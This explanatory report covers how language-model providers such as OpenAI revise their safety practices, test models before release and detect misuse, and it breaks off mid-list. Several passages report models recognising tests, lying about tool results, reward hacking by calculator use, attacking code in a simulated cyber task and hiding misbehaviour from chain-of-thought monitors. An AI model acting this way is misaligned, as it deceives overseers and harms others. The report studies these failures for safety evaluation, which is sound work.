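# How providers of commercial language models revise their safety practices after release

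## What are a provider's safety practices, and why are they called provisional?

A large language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to write text, such as answers, summaries and computer code. Most people use one through a provider, a company that keeps the model on its own machines and offers access through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other firms' software send requests and get replies. OpenAI, which makes the app ChatGPT, opened its API to developers and researchers in June 2020. Other providers include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Cohere and AI21 Labs.

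A provider's safety practices are everything it does to limit harm from its models, from rules for customers to plans for catastrophic risks. They are called provisional because providers change them while the models are on sale, sometimes within days, and often announce in advance that more changes will follow. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) states "We update as we learn" and lists fourteen dated revisions since February 2021.

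### The layers of practice

Providers use several kinds of protection because each one has gaps, and an accident should require all of them to fail at once. OpenAI explained in *How we think about safety and alignment* (early 2025) that it took this idea from fields such as aerospace and nuclear power.

| Layer | What it is | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Published rules for customers | What people may do with the model, on pain of losing access |
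| Post-training | The training after the first, general stage | How the model answers and what it refuses |
| Filters and classifiers | Smaller automated systems that label text, for example as hate speech | Which requests and answers get through, and which ones staff look at |
| Monitoring | Continuing review of activity, by software and by people | How soon the provider notices misuse or a faulty update |
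| Staged access | Release to a small or approved group first | Who can use a model, and how heavily |
| Release review | Tests and a decision before launch | Whether a model goes out, and with which safeguards |
| System card | A report that accompanies a new model | What outsiders know of its tests, risks and limitations |
| Behaviour specification | A published description of how the model should behave | The target for training and testing |
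| Safety framework | A published policy on severe risks, such as help with biological weapons | Which level of dangerous ability calls for stronger safeguards |

A usage policy binds customers, a behaviour specification describes how the model is meant to behave, and a safety framework binds the company. OpenAI's behaviour specification is its Model Spec, and its safety framework is the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's equivalents are the constitution for its Claude models and the Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI explained that it writes the Spec mainly for people, not for the model, so that outsiders can tell faults from intended behaviour.

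OpenAI publishes the dates of many of its changes, and they show that some layers change faster than others. The system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider places before every conversation, is about the quickest to change because the model doesn't need retraining. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company used a new system prompt on 22 January 2026 to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. A rollback, withdrawing an update and restoring the earlier version, can be nearly as quick. In June 2025, OpenAI's monitoring tools detected more flagged content from a new version of its model o4-mini, and the company withdrew that version less than a week after launching it.

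Post-training takes longer. In October 2025, about two months after GPT-5 came out, OpenAI released an updated GPT-5 Instant trained to recognise signs of mental distress. In the meantime, it had used a router, which was faster to put in place, to pass sensitive parts of conversations to a model that reasons at more length before answering. Classifiers are between the two in speed, since a provider can retrain one or make it stricter without changing the main model.

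Staged access can change customer by customer. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of OpenAI's announcements, the company released GPT-6 Rosalind Research, a life sciences model, on 30 October 2026 only to organisations it had approved for research access, and approval for a sister product did not count.

The published rules change more slowly. OpenAI announced its latest usage policy on 21 October 2026, with effect from 20 November. It revised the Model Spec five times between September 2025 and October 2026, but revising the text does not itself change the models. OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of what its models do, and training can lag further. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that when OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values on 29 October 2026,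 it acknowledged that current models did not yet fully reflect the new version. The safety framework changes least often. OpenAI (2023) issued the first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and called it a living document. Version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), came sixteen months later, and after another sixteen months the company was rewriting it again, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

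Release reviews and system cards each concern one model at one moment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, describes how the company handles both, to show how it meets Californian and European law on the most capable models. Before launch, staff test a model for signs that it has reached a more dangerous tier of ability, and an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations. If the remaining risk is too high, the company does not release the model until added safeguards bring the risk down. For its most capable models, it decides every six months whether the risk report needs an update, which it can skip if, for example, the model's abilities have not materially changed. The tests can change sooner. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model after seeing failures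 that its existing tests had missed, then built new tests from those failures.

By late 2026, some of the layers applied well before release. On 18 November, OpenAI set out safeguards for three stages (research, internal use and external use), according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). One research safeguard is a switch that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of the order.

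### Iterative deployment

The method that ties these layers together is iterative deployment: a provider releases models in steps and uses what each release teaches to make the next one safer. OpenAI gave an early and fairly concrete account of it on 3 March 2022, in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), after almost two years of running its API. The company listed five things it did around each release:

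1. It analysed the risks beforehand, with safety tests and red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm. It checked InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, for any loss of safety in this way.
2. It started with few users. Both GPT-3 and InstructGPT began as private betas, open only to a limited group.
3. It ran pilots of new kinds of use with a small number of customers.
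4. It kept watch on use, by reviewing what customers were building and by capping how much text they could generate and how often they could send requests.
5. It looked back afterwards at safety incidents and major launches.

One pilot shows how the steps were meant to inform the rules. OpenAI at first capped the length of GPT-3's answers because earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand, and it expected more such articles. A trial of longer answers then showed that the caps had little effect on policy violations, and the company came to think that short posts, which amplify misleading content, might be the bigger danger.

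OpenAI also admitted to mistakes. It had filtered toxic material out of GPT-3's training data less thoroughly than it might have, because it first thought of the model as an internal research project. It had also responded slowly to some misuse for which it had no clear policy. It still believed its approach had reduced harm compared with a more hands-off one, but published no figures for that comparison. It added that other companies need not follow the same path.

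The 2025 account rests on OpenAI's broader claim that very powerful AI will arrive through a continuous series of systems, and that developers learn how to make each new one safe by studying the one already in use. OpenAI had earlier expected a single jump, and it withheld its model GPT-2 in 2019 partly for that reason. On the newer view, releasing a model also gives society time to adapt and gives users the benefits sooner. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its own history. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* that a real chance of human extinction is a reason to wait.

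### The joint recommendation of June 2022

Three months after OpenAI described its own method, it tried to set common rules with Cohere and AI21 Labs. On 2 June 2022 the three companies published a "preliminary set of best practices" for anyone who develops or deploys a large language model. The full text, in OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022), fits on a page and has three parts.

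In the part on prohibiting misuse, the companies ask providers to publish usage guidelines that forbid material harm, such as spam, fraud and astroturfing (faked grassroots support). Providers should name the fields where use needs extra scrutiny and rule out high-risk uses, such as classifying people by protected characteristics. They should also build ways to enforce these rules. The companies suggest rate limits, content filters, monitoring for unusual activity, and approval of each customer's application before it goes live.

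To limit unintentional harm, providers should evaluate their models thoroughly, reduce sources of bias in the training data, and train the models to avoid unsafe behaviour, for instance with human feedback. Prevention cannot remove every fault, so providers should also document known weaknesses, such as a tendency to write insecure code.

The last part, on collaboration with stakeholders, calls for teams with diverse backgrounds, public disclosure of lessons about safety and misuse, and decent treatment of the workers the models depend on. For example, people who label disturbing text should be able to opt out of a given task.

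The companies said these principles came specifically from their experience with APIs, and hoped that other kinds of provider would find them useful too. Rate limits, monitoring systems and approval processes work only while the model runs on the provider's machines. A company that publishes open weights, model files that anyone can download and run, cannot apply these controls to copies that others run, and it cannot recall those copies. Most of the part on enforcement therefore does not carry over to open models, though the parts on evaluation, documentation and labour do.

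The companies also wrote that they expected the recommendations to "change significantly over time" because commercial uses and the safety questions around them were new. They committed to updating the text with the wider community.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre, sent statements of support. None committed to specific measures. Anthropic said the models had "significant inherent safety issues" and called the practices an important step. Google praised the emphasis on principles and documentation.

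The fifth supporter, Percy Liang, who directed Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, commended the three companies for taking a first step but said that the legitimacy of the process matters as well as the result. *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) had made this argument two weeks earlier. It held that developers should not each settle their release policies alone, because one careless release can hurt everybody and commercial pressure leads companies to underinvest in responsibility. It focused less on which policy was right than on how the community should decide on one.

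They proposed a review board of academics, companies and civil society to consider researchers' requests for access to models. They rightly warned that the public would be unlikely to trust a board dominated by developers. Yet they left the final decision with the developer, provided that outsiders could see any departure from the board's advice. The proposal covered access for research, not commercial products, so it could not simply have replaced the joint recommendation. Still, it shows a gap in that recommendation, which gave nobody except the three providers that wrote it a formal part in changing its rules for providers.

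### Reasons to expect change

The three companies' explanation in 2022, that the uses were new, has held up well. The log of changes to OpenAI's usage policy shows that the company revised its rules as its products changed. In February 2021 it clarified that customers could not build generators of tweets or Instagram posts; in August it added guidance on code generation; in October 2026 it wrote rules for platforms that pass on direct access to its models. OpenAI also added principles to its Model Spec for agents, systems that take actions in the world, in September 2025, and for users under 18 that December. It presented even its new teen-safety policies for developers, issued in March 2026, as a starting point and not a final definition, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026).

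Models also change, so guidance written for one model may be unnecessary for a later one. The Model Spec used to advise models to show their working before answering a hard calculation. Later models learned to do this in training, and in August 2026 OpenAI removed guidance that it had meant for an older generation. OpenAI also cautions that findings from earlier models are useful but "not definitive" for later ones, which limits how much a provider can rely on experience from past releases.

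The misuse OpenAI encountered did not match the forecasts. The company had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but the misuse included spam for dubious medical products.

The most persistent difficulty is measuring risk. OpenAI reported in 2022 that academic tests often failed to reflect the risks it saw in practice. Some tests looked only at bias about occupations, some grouped every fault under "toxicity", and some used multiple-choice questions although real users ask for free text. Classifying single answers as harmful or harmless was hard, and estimating their effect on society at the scale of an API was harder; the company's internal studies "often raised more questions than answers". Four years later, some risks are still hard to measure. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI still calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory and warns that its tiers for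 loss of control over a model may change substantially, except those for AI that improves itself.

Providers will have to keep revising their rules about new uses and new models for as long as they build models. Rules that are provisional because providers know too little about misuse and measurement should change less as providers gain experience. OpenAI revised its usage policy nine times in 2021 and 2022 and only five times in the four years since, which is a faint sign of this. But the later revisions were often larger, and other documents had come to cover part of what the policy did, so the lower count proves little.

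### The self-interested reason

A provider can also easily drop a rule that it calls provisional. Critics had doubts of this kind from the start. The day after the joint recommendation came out, VentureBeat called it rather abstract, noted that nobody could enforce it even against its signatories, and suggested that the companies might be preparing early for the European Union's AI Act, then still in draft. Liang and colleagues made the more general point that a company willing to address risks now may have different commitments later.

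A provider can make the same edit because it has learned something or because the change is convenient, so readers need other evidence to tell which. A provider that has learned something can publish the finding that changed its mind, preferably with numbers. Its revisions should follow the evidence even when doing so loses customers or delays a launch, and they should come after a discovery rather than a competitor's release. It should also check how the new rule performs and restore the old one if the new one does worse.

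In June 2022 the three companies listed application approval among the ways to enforce usage rules. On 25 October OpenAI stopped making developers wait for approval, and on 9 November it stopped requiring them to register applications, saying that it would look for violations by automated and manual means instead. This broke no promise, because the companies had written only that enforcement "may include" approval. OpenAI may well have learned that monitoring worked better; it had already ended the waiting list for its API, citing more confidence in its ability to detect misuse. Dropping approval also removed an obstacle for paying customers. An outsider cannot tell which reason mattered more, since the log has only a line or two on each change and no rate of violations before or after.

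Four years later, OpenAI again required approval for some customers. Under the policy in force since 20 November 2026, platforms that pass on direct access to OpenAI's models need approval, as do national security and law enforcement users. This counts against the simplest version of the suspicion, that provisional rules only ever get lighter.

The same revision contains a rule that serves both motives. OpenAI forbids customers to use its models' output to train models meant as substitutes for its own. Its stated reason is safety, since the new model may acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards. But a rule aimed purely at unsafe models would apply whether or not they compete with OpenAI. Although a general-purpose substitute is also the kind of model most likely to have dangerous abilities, the ban's scope matches OpenAI's commercial interests more closely than it matches the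 risk.

Critics have a stronger case against the 2025 revision of the Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, which had earlier ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, would now consider releasing one with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar model. The Decoder reported a further condition, that overall risk must not increase. Even with that condition, OpenAI would be changing its practice in response to a competitor's release, from which it would learn little about the safety of its own model.

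### What became of the 2022 text

The joint recommendation seems never to have changed, although its authors expected it to change significantly. In August 2026 OpenAI's page still had the wording of June 2022, including the word "preliminary" and the promise of updates. The opening of AI21 Labs' page, *Best practices for deploying language models*, was also unchanged in April 2025. No later joint version is known, and neither company's page has a withdrawal notice.

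Other documents now cover most of its subjects. OpenAI sets out its prohibitions on misuse in its usage policy, its expectations for model behaviour in the Model Spec, which dates from 2024, and its treatment of severe risks in the Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Governance Framework. Industry bodies and legislation cover part of the sharing of lessons. No OpenAI document obviously continues the principle about the working conditions of data labellers.

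Unlike the joint text, the newer documents include a procedure for changing them. The three companies behind the joint text named no one to keep it current and set no review date, but gave interested readers an email address. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the officers who may propose changes and puts the company's legal department in charge of the process. Material changes go before a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and the board of the company's Irish subsidiary. The company must publish its justification within 30 days and reassess the whole framework at least once a year. That timetable comes from two laws. But the officers, lawyers and boards all belong to OpenAI, so Liang's question about who should decide remains about as open as it was in 2022.

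## What do tests before release miss?

Before releasing a model, a provider gives it test prompts and counts the bad answers. That count can be a poor guide to what happens after release, for three reasons. The tests may leave out the situation in which the model goes wrong. Their prompts may differ from what users write, so the failure rate in the test may be far from the rate in use. The model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently than it would with a real user.

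### Missing situations and unrealistic prompts

In 2022, OpenAI criticised academic tests that were narrow or multiple-choice, ignored the setting in which a model would work, or used prompts in a style that real users seldom use. Some tests left out things that mattered in practice, such as whether a model obeyed a safety limit in its instructions. Others didn't cover erotic text, which the company had found to be associated with misuse. OpenAI attributed these gaps to academics seldom building data sets to help someone run a product, and it began to write its own tests.

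A provider's own tests can miss faults that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery when it released its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew within days.

OpenAI now takes many test prompts from real conversations to make its tests more realistic. For its Challenging Prompts set, it picks conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. These prompts show where a model is weak, but the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on OpenAI's flagship model of that September, warns that failure rates on them do not represent ordinary use.

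A new model can even do better than its predecessor in tests before release but worse in real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used OpenAI's own data to compare how often several of its models gave disallowed answers in tests and in real use. GPT-5.1 gave a disallowed sexual answer to 6.6% of the challenging prompts on that subject, and GPT-5.2 to 3.9%. In real use, the rate rose from 53 per 100,000 answers for GPT-5.1 to 89 for GPT-5.2.

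### The arithmetic of rare failures

Even perfectly realistic prompts reveal little about rare failures unless testers use a great many prompts. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer with probability p, independently each time. The chance that n trials show no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If no failure occurs, the highest p compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the highest compatible p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

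| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures at that rate in 100 million answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 |

A provider that wants to rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000 therefore needs about 300,000 trials without a harmful answer, and a model at that rate would still give about 1,000 harmful answers in every 100 million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways such a total can arise. A few prompts may trigger the behaviour routinely, or many prompts may each have a tiny chance of triggering it. In the second case, each prompt looks safe when a tester tries it, and the risk appears only when the chances add up across all users.

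The rule of three is also optimistic, because it assumes that the test prompts come from the same mix as real ones and that the grader catches every failure. If the grader misses half of them, the tester needs twice as many trials. Williams and colleagues used a stricter standard when searching real conversations with GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that their audit would detect a new kind only if it occurred at least ten times in the sample, and they allowed for up to ten such kinds. With about 700,000 conversations, they could rule out only rates above roughly 1 in 35,000, whereas the rule of three would have given a limit of about 1 in 233,000.

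Some methods need fewer trials. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often, sample answers from the altered version, and correct the result for the alteration. With 500 samples they can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, a rate that would otherwise take 30,000 trials without a failure to rule out. But each estimate applies to a particular prompt, so testers still need the right prompt.

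### Models that recognise a test

The third problem is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. OpenAI's 2022 list did not include it. An early sign came in 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus speculated during a retrieval task that somebody had inserted the text it was meant to find as a joke or to check that it was paying attention.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 models. The researchers showed each model records of tests and of real conversations and asked, in several wordings, which was which. Their score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition would give 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families always scored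 highest in its family. Because the researchers asked directly, they treat these scores as an upper limit on what the models would notice unprompted.

Recognising a test can change how a model behaves, but does not always do so. Some of the best evidence that it can comes from experiments on models' internal activity. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reports that Abdelnabi and Salem changed how models responded to harmful requests by manipulating the internal signals that go with being in a test. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*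 (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that saying they are in a test has little effect on how reasoning models behave.

In some settings, models rarely write that they are being tested. In the experiments of *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models did so less than 5% of the time in every condition. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports an extremely low rate, with the caveat that a model may recognise a test without saying so in its chain of thought, the reasoning text it produces before it answers. For *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models, and it could separate test prompts from real ones better than chance for all six. The number of such statements is therefore a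 lower limit on how often models recognise tests, and it doesn't show how often recognition affects their behaviour.

Low rates of misbehaviour in testing can be weak evidence of alignment if the model recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had three days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra remarked on being in a test in 50.6% of samples. Given this rate and the short testing time, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had seen were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to give any alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

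A model that recognises a test may also behave worse than it would in real use. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra hard cybersecurity tasks in a simulated environment. In 60 of the 499 runs where the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra took malicious actions outside its task, such as attacking open-source code. It also frequently considered that the environment might be simulated. The institute noted that the result is much weaker evidence of real danger if Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real. But in real incidents, models from other companies had wrongly called parts of their surroundings simulated before taking such actions, so the belief is not much of a safeguard.

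### How deployment simulation works

OpenAI's main attempt to deal with all three problems together is deployment simulation, in which a new model answers messages from real conversations held with an earlier one. The company announced it on 16 June 2026 in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. They sample real conversation openings. They pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and discard the rest.
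2. They have the new model write the next answer, in conditions as close to the real product as they can manage. They stop after one answer because early experiments with longer continuations brought no meaningful improvement.
3. They audit the new answers with an automated system that looks for kinds of misbehaviour nobody is tracking yet.
4. They add anything important to the list of tracked behaviours, freeze the instructions for the model that grades the answers, and record how often each behaviour occurs. Those rates are the forecast, which can inform the decision to release.
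5. After release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model. They check whether the list missed an important behaviour, whether each rate moved in the direction they expected, and how close the forecasts were.

For example, a user may have asked GPT-5.2 three questions. The team might keep the conversation through the second question and replace GPT-5.2's reply to it with one from GPT-5.4.

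Nobody has to imagine the situations in advance, so the team can widen coverage largely by running more conversations. The team samples the prompts at random from real use, which makes the mix realistic. The conversations also give the model few signs that it is being tested. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to sort records into tests and real use, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of conventional tests as tests, often because of cues such as an exam-style question or a request for a file named "solution.py". It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. Some of the real conversations were from people informally trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

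Li and colleagues found a limit to this realism in an earlier version of the method. Old conversations still contain text by the original model. They had various models rewrite up to the last nine messages of old conversations, but the models still rated conversations that had begun with Claude as more like real use than those that had begun with GPT or Gemini. This matters less for OpenAI, which replays conversations with its own earlier models, than for testers who have to use another company's conversations.

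### How accurate the forecasts were

The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four releases of the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. Using GPT-5 as the starting point, it estimated rates retrospectively for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.4, it registered its predicted rates for 20 categories: 11 kinds of disallowed or unsafe content, such as hate, and 9 kinds of misaligned behaviour, such as lying about tools (misreporting or inventing what a tool returned).

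All the conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team excluded business accounts and API customers, so the results may not hold for them. The team also used the same grading model, GPT-5 Thinking, before and after release. If that model overlooked a fault both times, the forecast for that fault would look accurate.

OpenAI gives the most prominence to how often the simulation predicted the direction of change. Among comparable categories whose real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for Challenging Prompts. A forum version of the announcement, also called *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, attributes these results to the GPT-5.4 study, but nine of the 13 cases come from the two earlier releases.

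Three of the baseline's six misses concern extremism. The Challenging Prompts on that subject produced no failures for any of the models, so they could not show a change in either direction, and the team counted each tie as a miss. The rule of three explains this weakness of small test sets. Without those three cases, the comparison would be 9 out of 10 against the baseline's 7. Across all 27 comparable cases, including those where the rate hardly moved, it was 20 against 16.

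The team also reports a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates, measured on a logarithmic scale across 60 pairs. Some behaviours are hundreds of times more common than others, so any forecast that ranks them roughly correctly will produce a high correlation. Calculated from the published rates for GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that reuses GPT-5.2's real rates.

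A selection of the GPT-5.4 results shows how uneven the forecasts were. All rates are per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

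The first row shows the method's best result. Lying about tools became three times as common, and the team's forecast was almost exact. But the method did not predict the large rise in emotional reliance. For 8 of the 11 kinds of disallowed or unsafe content, the forecast was too low, which is the more dangerous direction for a provider deciding whether to release a model. OpenAI puts the median error across all its forecasts at a factor of 1.5, and says the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger.

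### The comparison with doing nothing

The team compared the simulation's forecasts with the assumption that nothing would change, scoring each by how surprising it made the real outcome. If the forecast rate of bad answers is p, and K of N real answers are bad, the score is −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N, and lower is better. The team then calculated how likely an advantage at least as large as the observed one would be if the simulation were really no better. Researchers usually look for a probability, or p-value, below 0.05.

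| Version of the GPT-5.4 forecasts | Against unchanged rates | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2026, before release | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but before the team looked at the outcomes | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| Final version, with errors corrected | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

The simulation never significantly beat the assumption that rates stay the same. The only forecasts the team made before release did not significantly beat Challenging Prompts either. The April version, which came from an improved simulation, did beat Challenging Prompts. After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes in its analysis, and correcting them made the method look worse. The team published all three versions and says the final result against Challenging Prompts should not count as confirmation.

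The main result depends heavily on a few common behaviours. In the final version, the simulation had the better score in 11 of 20 categories but the worse average. Its poor result on fabricated facts worsened its average by more than the whole gap between the two averages, while its good result on lying about tools improved it by nearly as much. With only 20 categories, one or two different outcomes could have reversed the ranking, so the test does not show that the method is useless.

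Williams and colleagues explain the result by noting that many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The simulation came closer than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. This counts in the method's favour, because large changes matter most for safety. But a provider does not know before release which rates will change a lot, so it cannot rely on the simulation for those alone.

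### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned calculator hacking, a minor deception in which a model uses its web browser tool to do a calculation while behaving as though it had run a search. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing what its developers wanted. The behaviour appeared with GPT-5.1. When the team later simulated that model's release, it found that its automated audit would have caught the problem before release. This was the only new kind of misalignment the team knew of in the period, and it was fairly common, so the result is little evidence of whether the audit would catch rarer faults.

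Finding a behaviour is also easier than predicting how common it will be. For GPT-5.4, the team forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's real rate had been 11.0, so the forecast implied a large improvement, but the problem became about three times as common.

To find out where such errors came from, the team had GPT-5.4 answer openings from its own real conversations. Because the model and the conversations were the same as in real use, any remaining difference had to come from the test environment. The team then isolated the effect of changes in what people ask by comparing these answers with GPT-5.4's answers to openings from older GPT-5.2 conversations. The test environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect test environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold.

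The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate the answers and the software behind ChatGPT, and they say they have since addressed it. If they are right, the method's worst failures are an engineering problem. Confirming that would require new forecasts checked against real use.

Changes in what people ask may be harder to deal with. For the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next. Changes to the system prompt and other adjustments explain some of this variation, but the team thinks it should have sampled only the most recent conversations. Old conversations also cannot show what users will do with an ability that no earlier model had.

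A simulation is likely to miss very rare failures, however good the software is. For example, a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. OpenAI says that in its experiments the method could not be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, so it still relies on adversarial tests and red teaming for rare but severe failures.

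### Agents that use tools

Agents' sessions are the hardest to simulate. A coding agent may call hundreds of tools in one session, to read files, run programs or send requests over a network. If testers let an unreleased model act on live systems, it could do the damage they want to predict. OpenAI instead has another model imitate the tools' responses.

Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. They showed a judge model a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. At first the judge picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The team then gave the imitating model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, where 50% would mean the judge could not tell the difference.

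OpenAI used the method again for GPT-6 Astra, on 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitoring system flagged 34 of Astra's answers as seriously misaligned, against 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It put none of Astra's answers in the top severity class, which covers misbehaviour that forms part of a broader plan. Even if the monitor missed nothing, such misbehaviour could still occur in up to about 1 in 18,000 tasks, by the rule of three at 95% confidence. The monitor may also have missed cases, because it relies on the chain of thought, and OpenAI found that Astra's is less likely than those of earlier models to reveal misbehaviour.

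The simulation was also less convincing this time. The judge picked the simulated session in 42.6% of cases, and Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. OpenAI replies that the original sessions came from a mixture of models, and that Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol after OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed awareness. Those points are reasonable for the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, but they do less to show that Astra's rate in the simulation matches its rate in real use. Tools that return errors or behave unexpectedly may be one cause of this awareness. According to a reply under the forum version of the announcement, they can prompt it in real sessions too.

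### Can outsiders check the method?

Outside researchers do not have OpenAI's private conversations, so the team tested a public substitute, WildChat. It contains conversations from 2023 and 2024 between ChatGPT and people who received free access in return for letting researchers publish the conversations. The team had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final answer for 100,000 of them.

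Forecasts based on WildChat were worse but still useful. They were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent private data. When two models were compared, the WildChat forecasts were right about which would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually cannot see a model's chain of thought either. For the misaligned behaviours, withholding it from the grader raised the average error from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. These results all concern chat with OpenAI's models. WildChat's conversations came from ChatGPT, so they may be a poorer guide to another company's models or to agents.

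No independent replication of the rate forecasts is known. Li and colleagues tested only whether replayed conversations look real to a model. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a related method that the digital bank Nubank uses for its customer-service agents. Nubank's staff run batches of 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes and have caught faults such as failed tool calls before customers encountered them. They use the simulations to screen changes and live tests with customers to judge the results, but they do not try to forecast how often a fault will occur. An outside group could use WildChat to make such forecasts for OpenAI's models, but only OpenAI can measure the rates in real use needed to check them.

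## How is misuse found, and how does it change the rules for users?

A provider can test a model before release, but it mostly learns what people will try to do with the model by watching them after release. What they try may differ a good deal from what the provider expected.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 is an early example. The company had studied influence operations (covert attempts to sway public opinion) since before GPT-3 came out. It focused its first guidelines and detection tools on misleading political content and, for its coding model Codex, malicious software. By March 2022, OpenAI had stopped hundreds of people and groups trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. Besides the medical spam mentioned earlier, it had found users role-playing racist fantasies with the model. Its cap on the length of answers had done little to prevent violations.

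OpenAI adapted its detection to the misuse it saw, building classifiers for erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm. It also used these classifiers to filter training data, so misuse by customers could affect the data used to train later models as well as the rules for customers.

### From a flag to a changed rule

OpenAI gave a fairly full account of its present process in April 2026, in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). It concerns violence, and has four steps:

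1. Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave. They include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with a list of known harmful ones.
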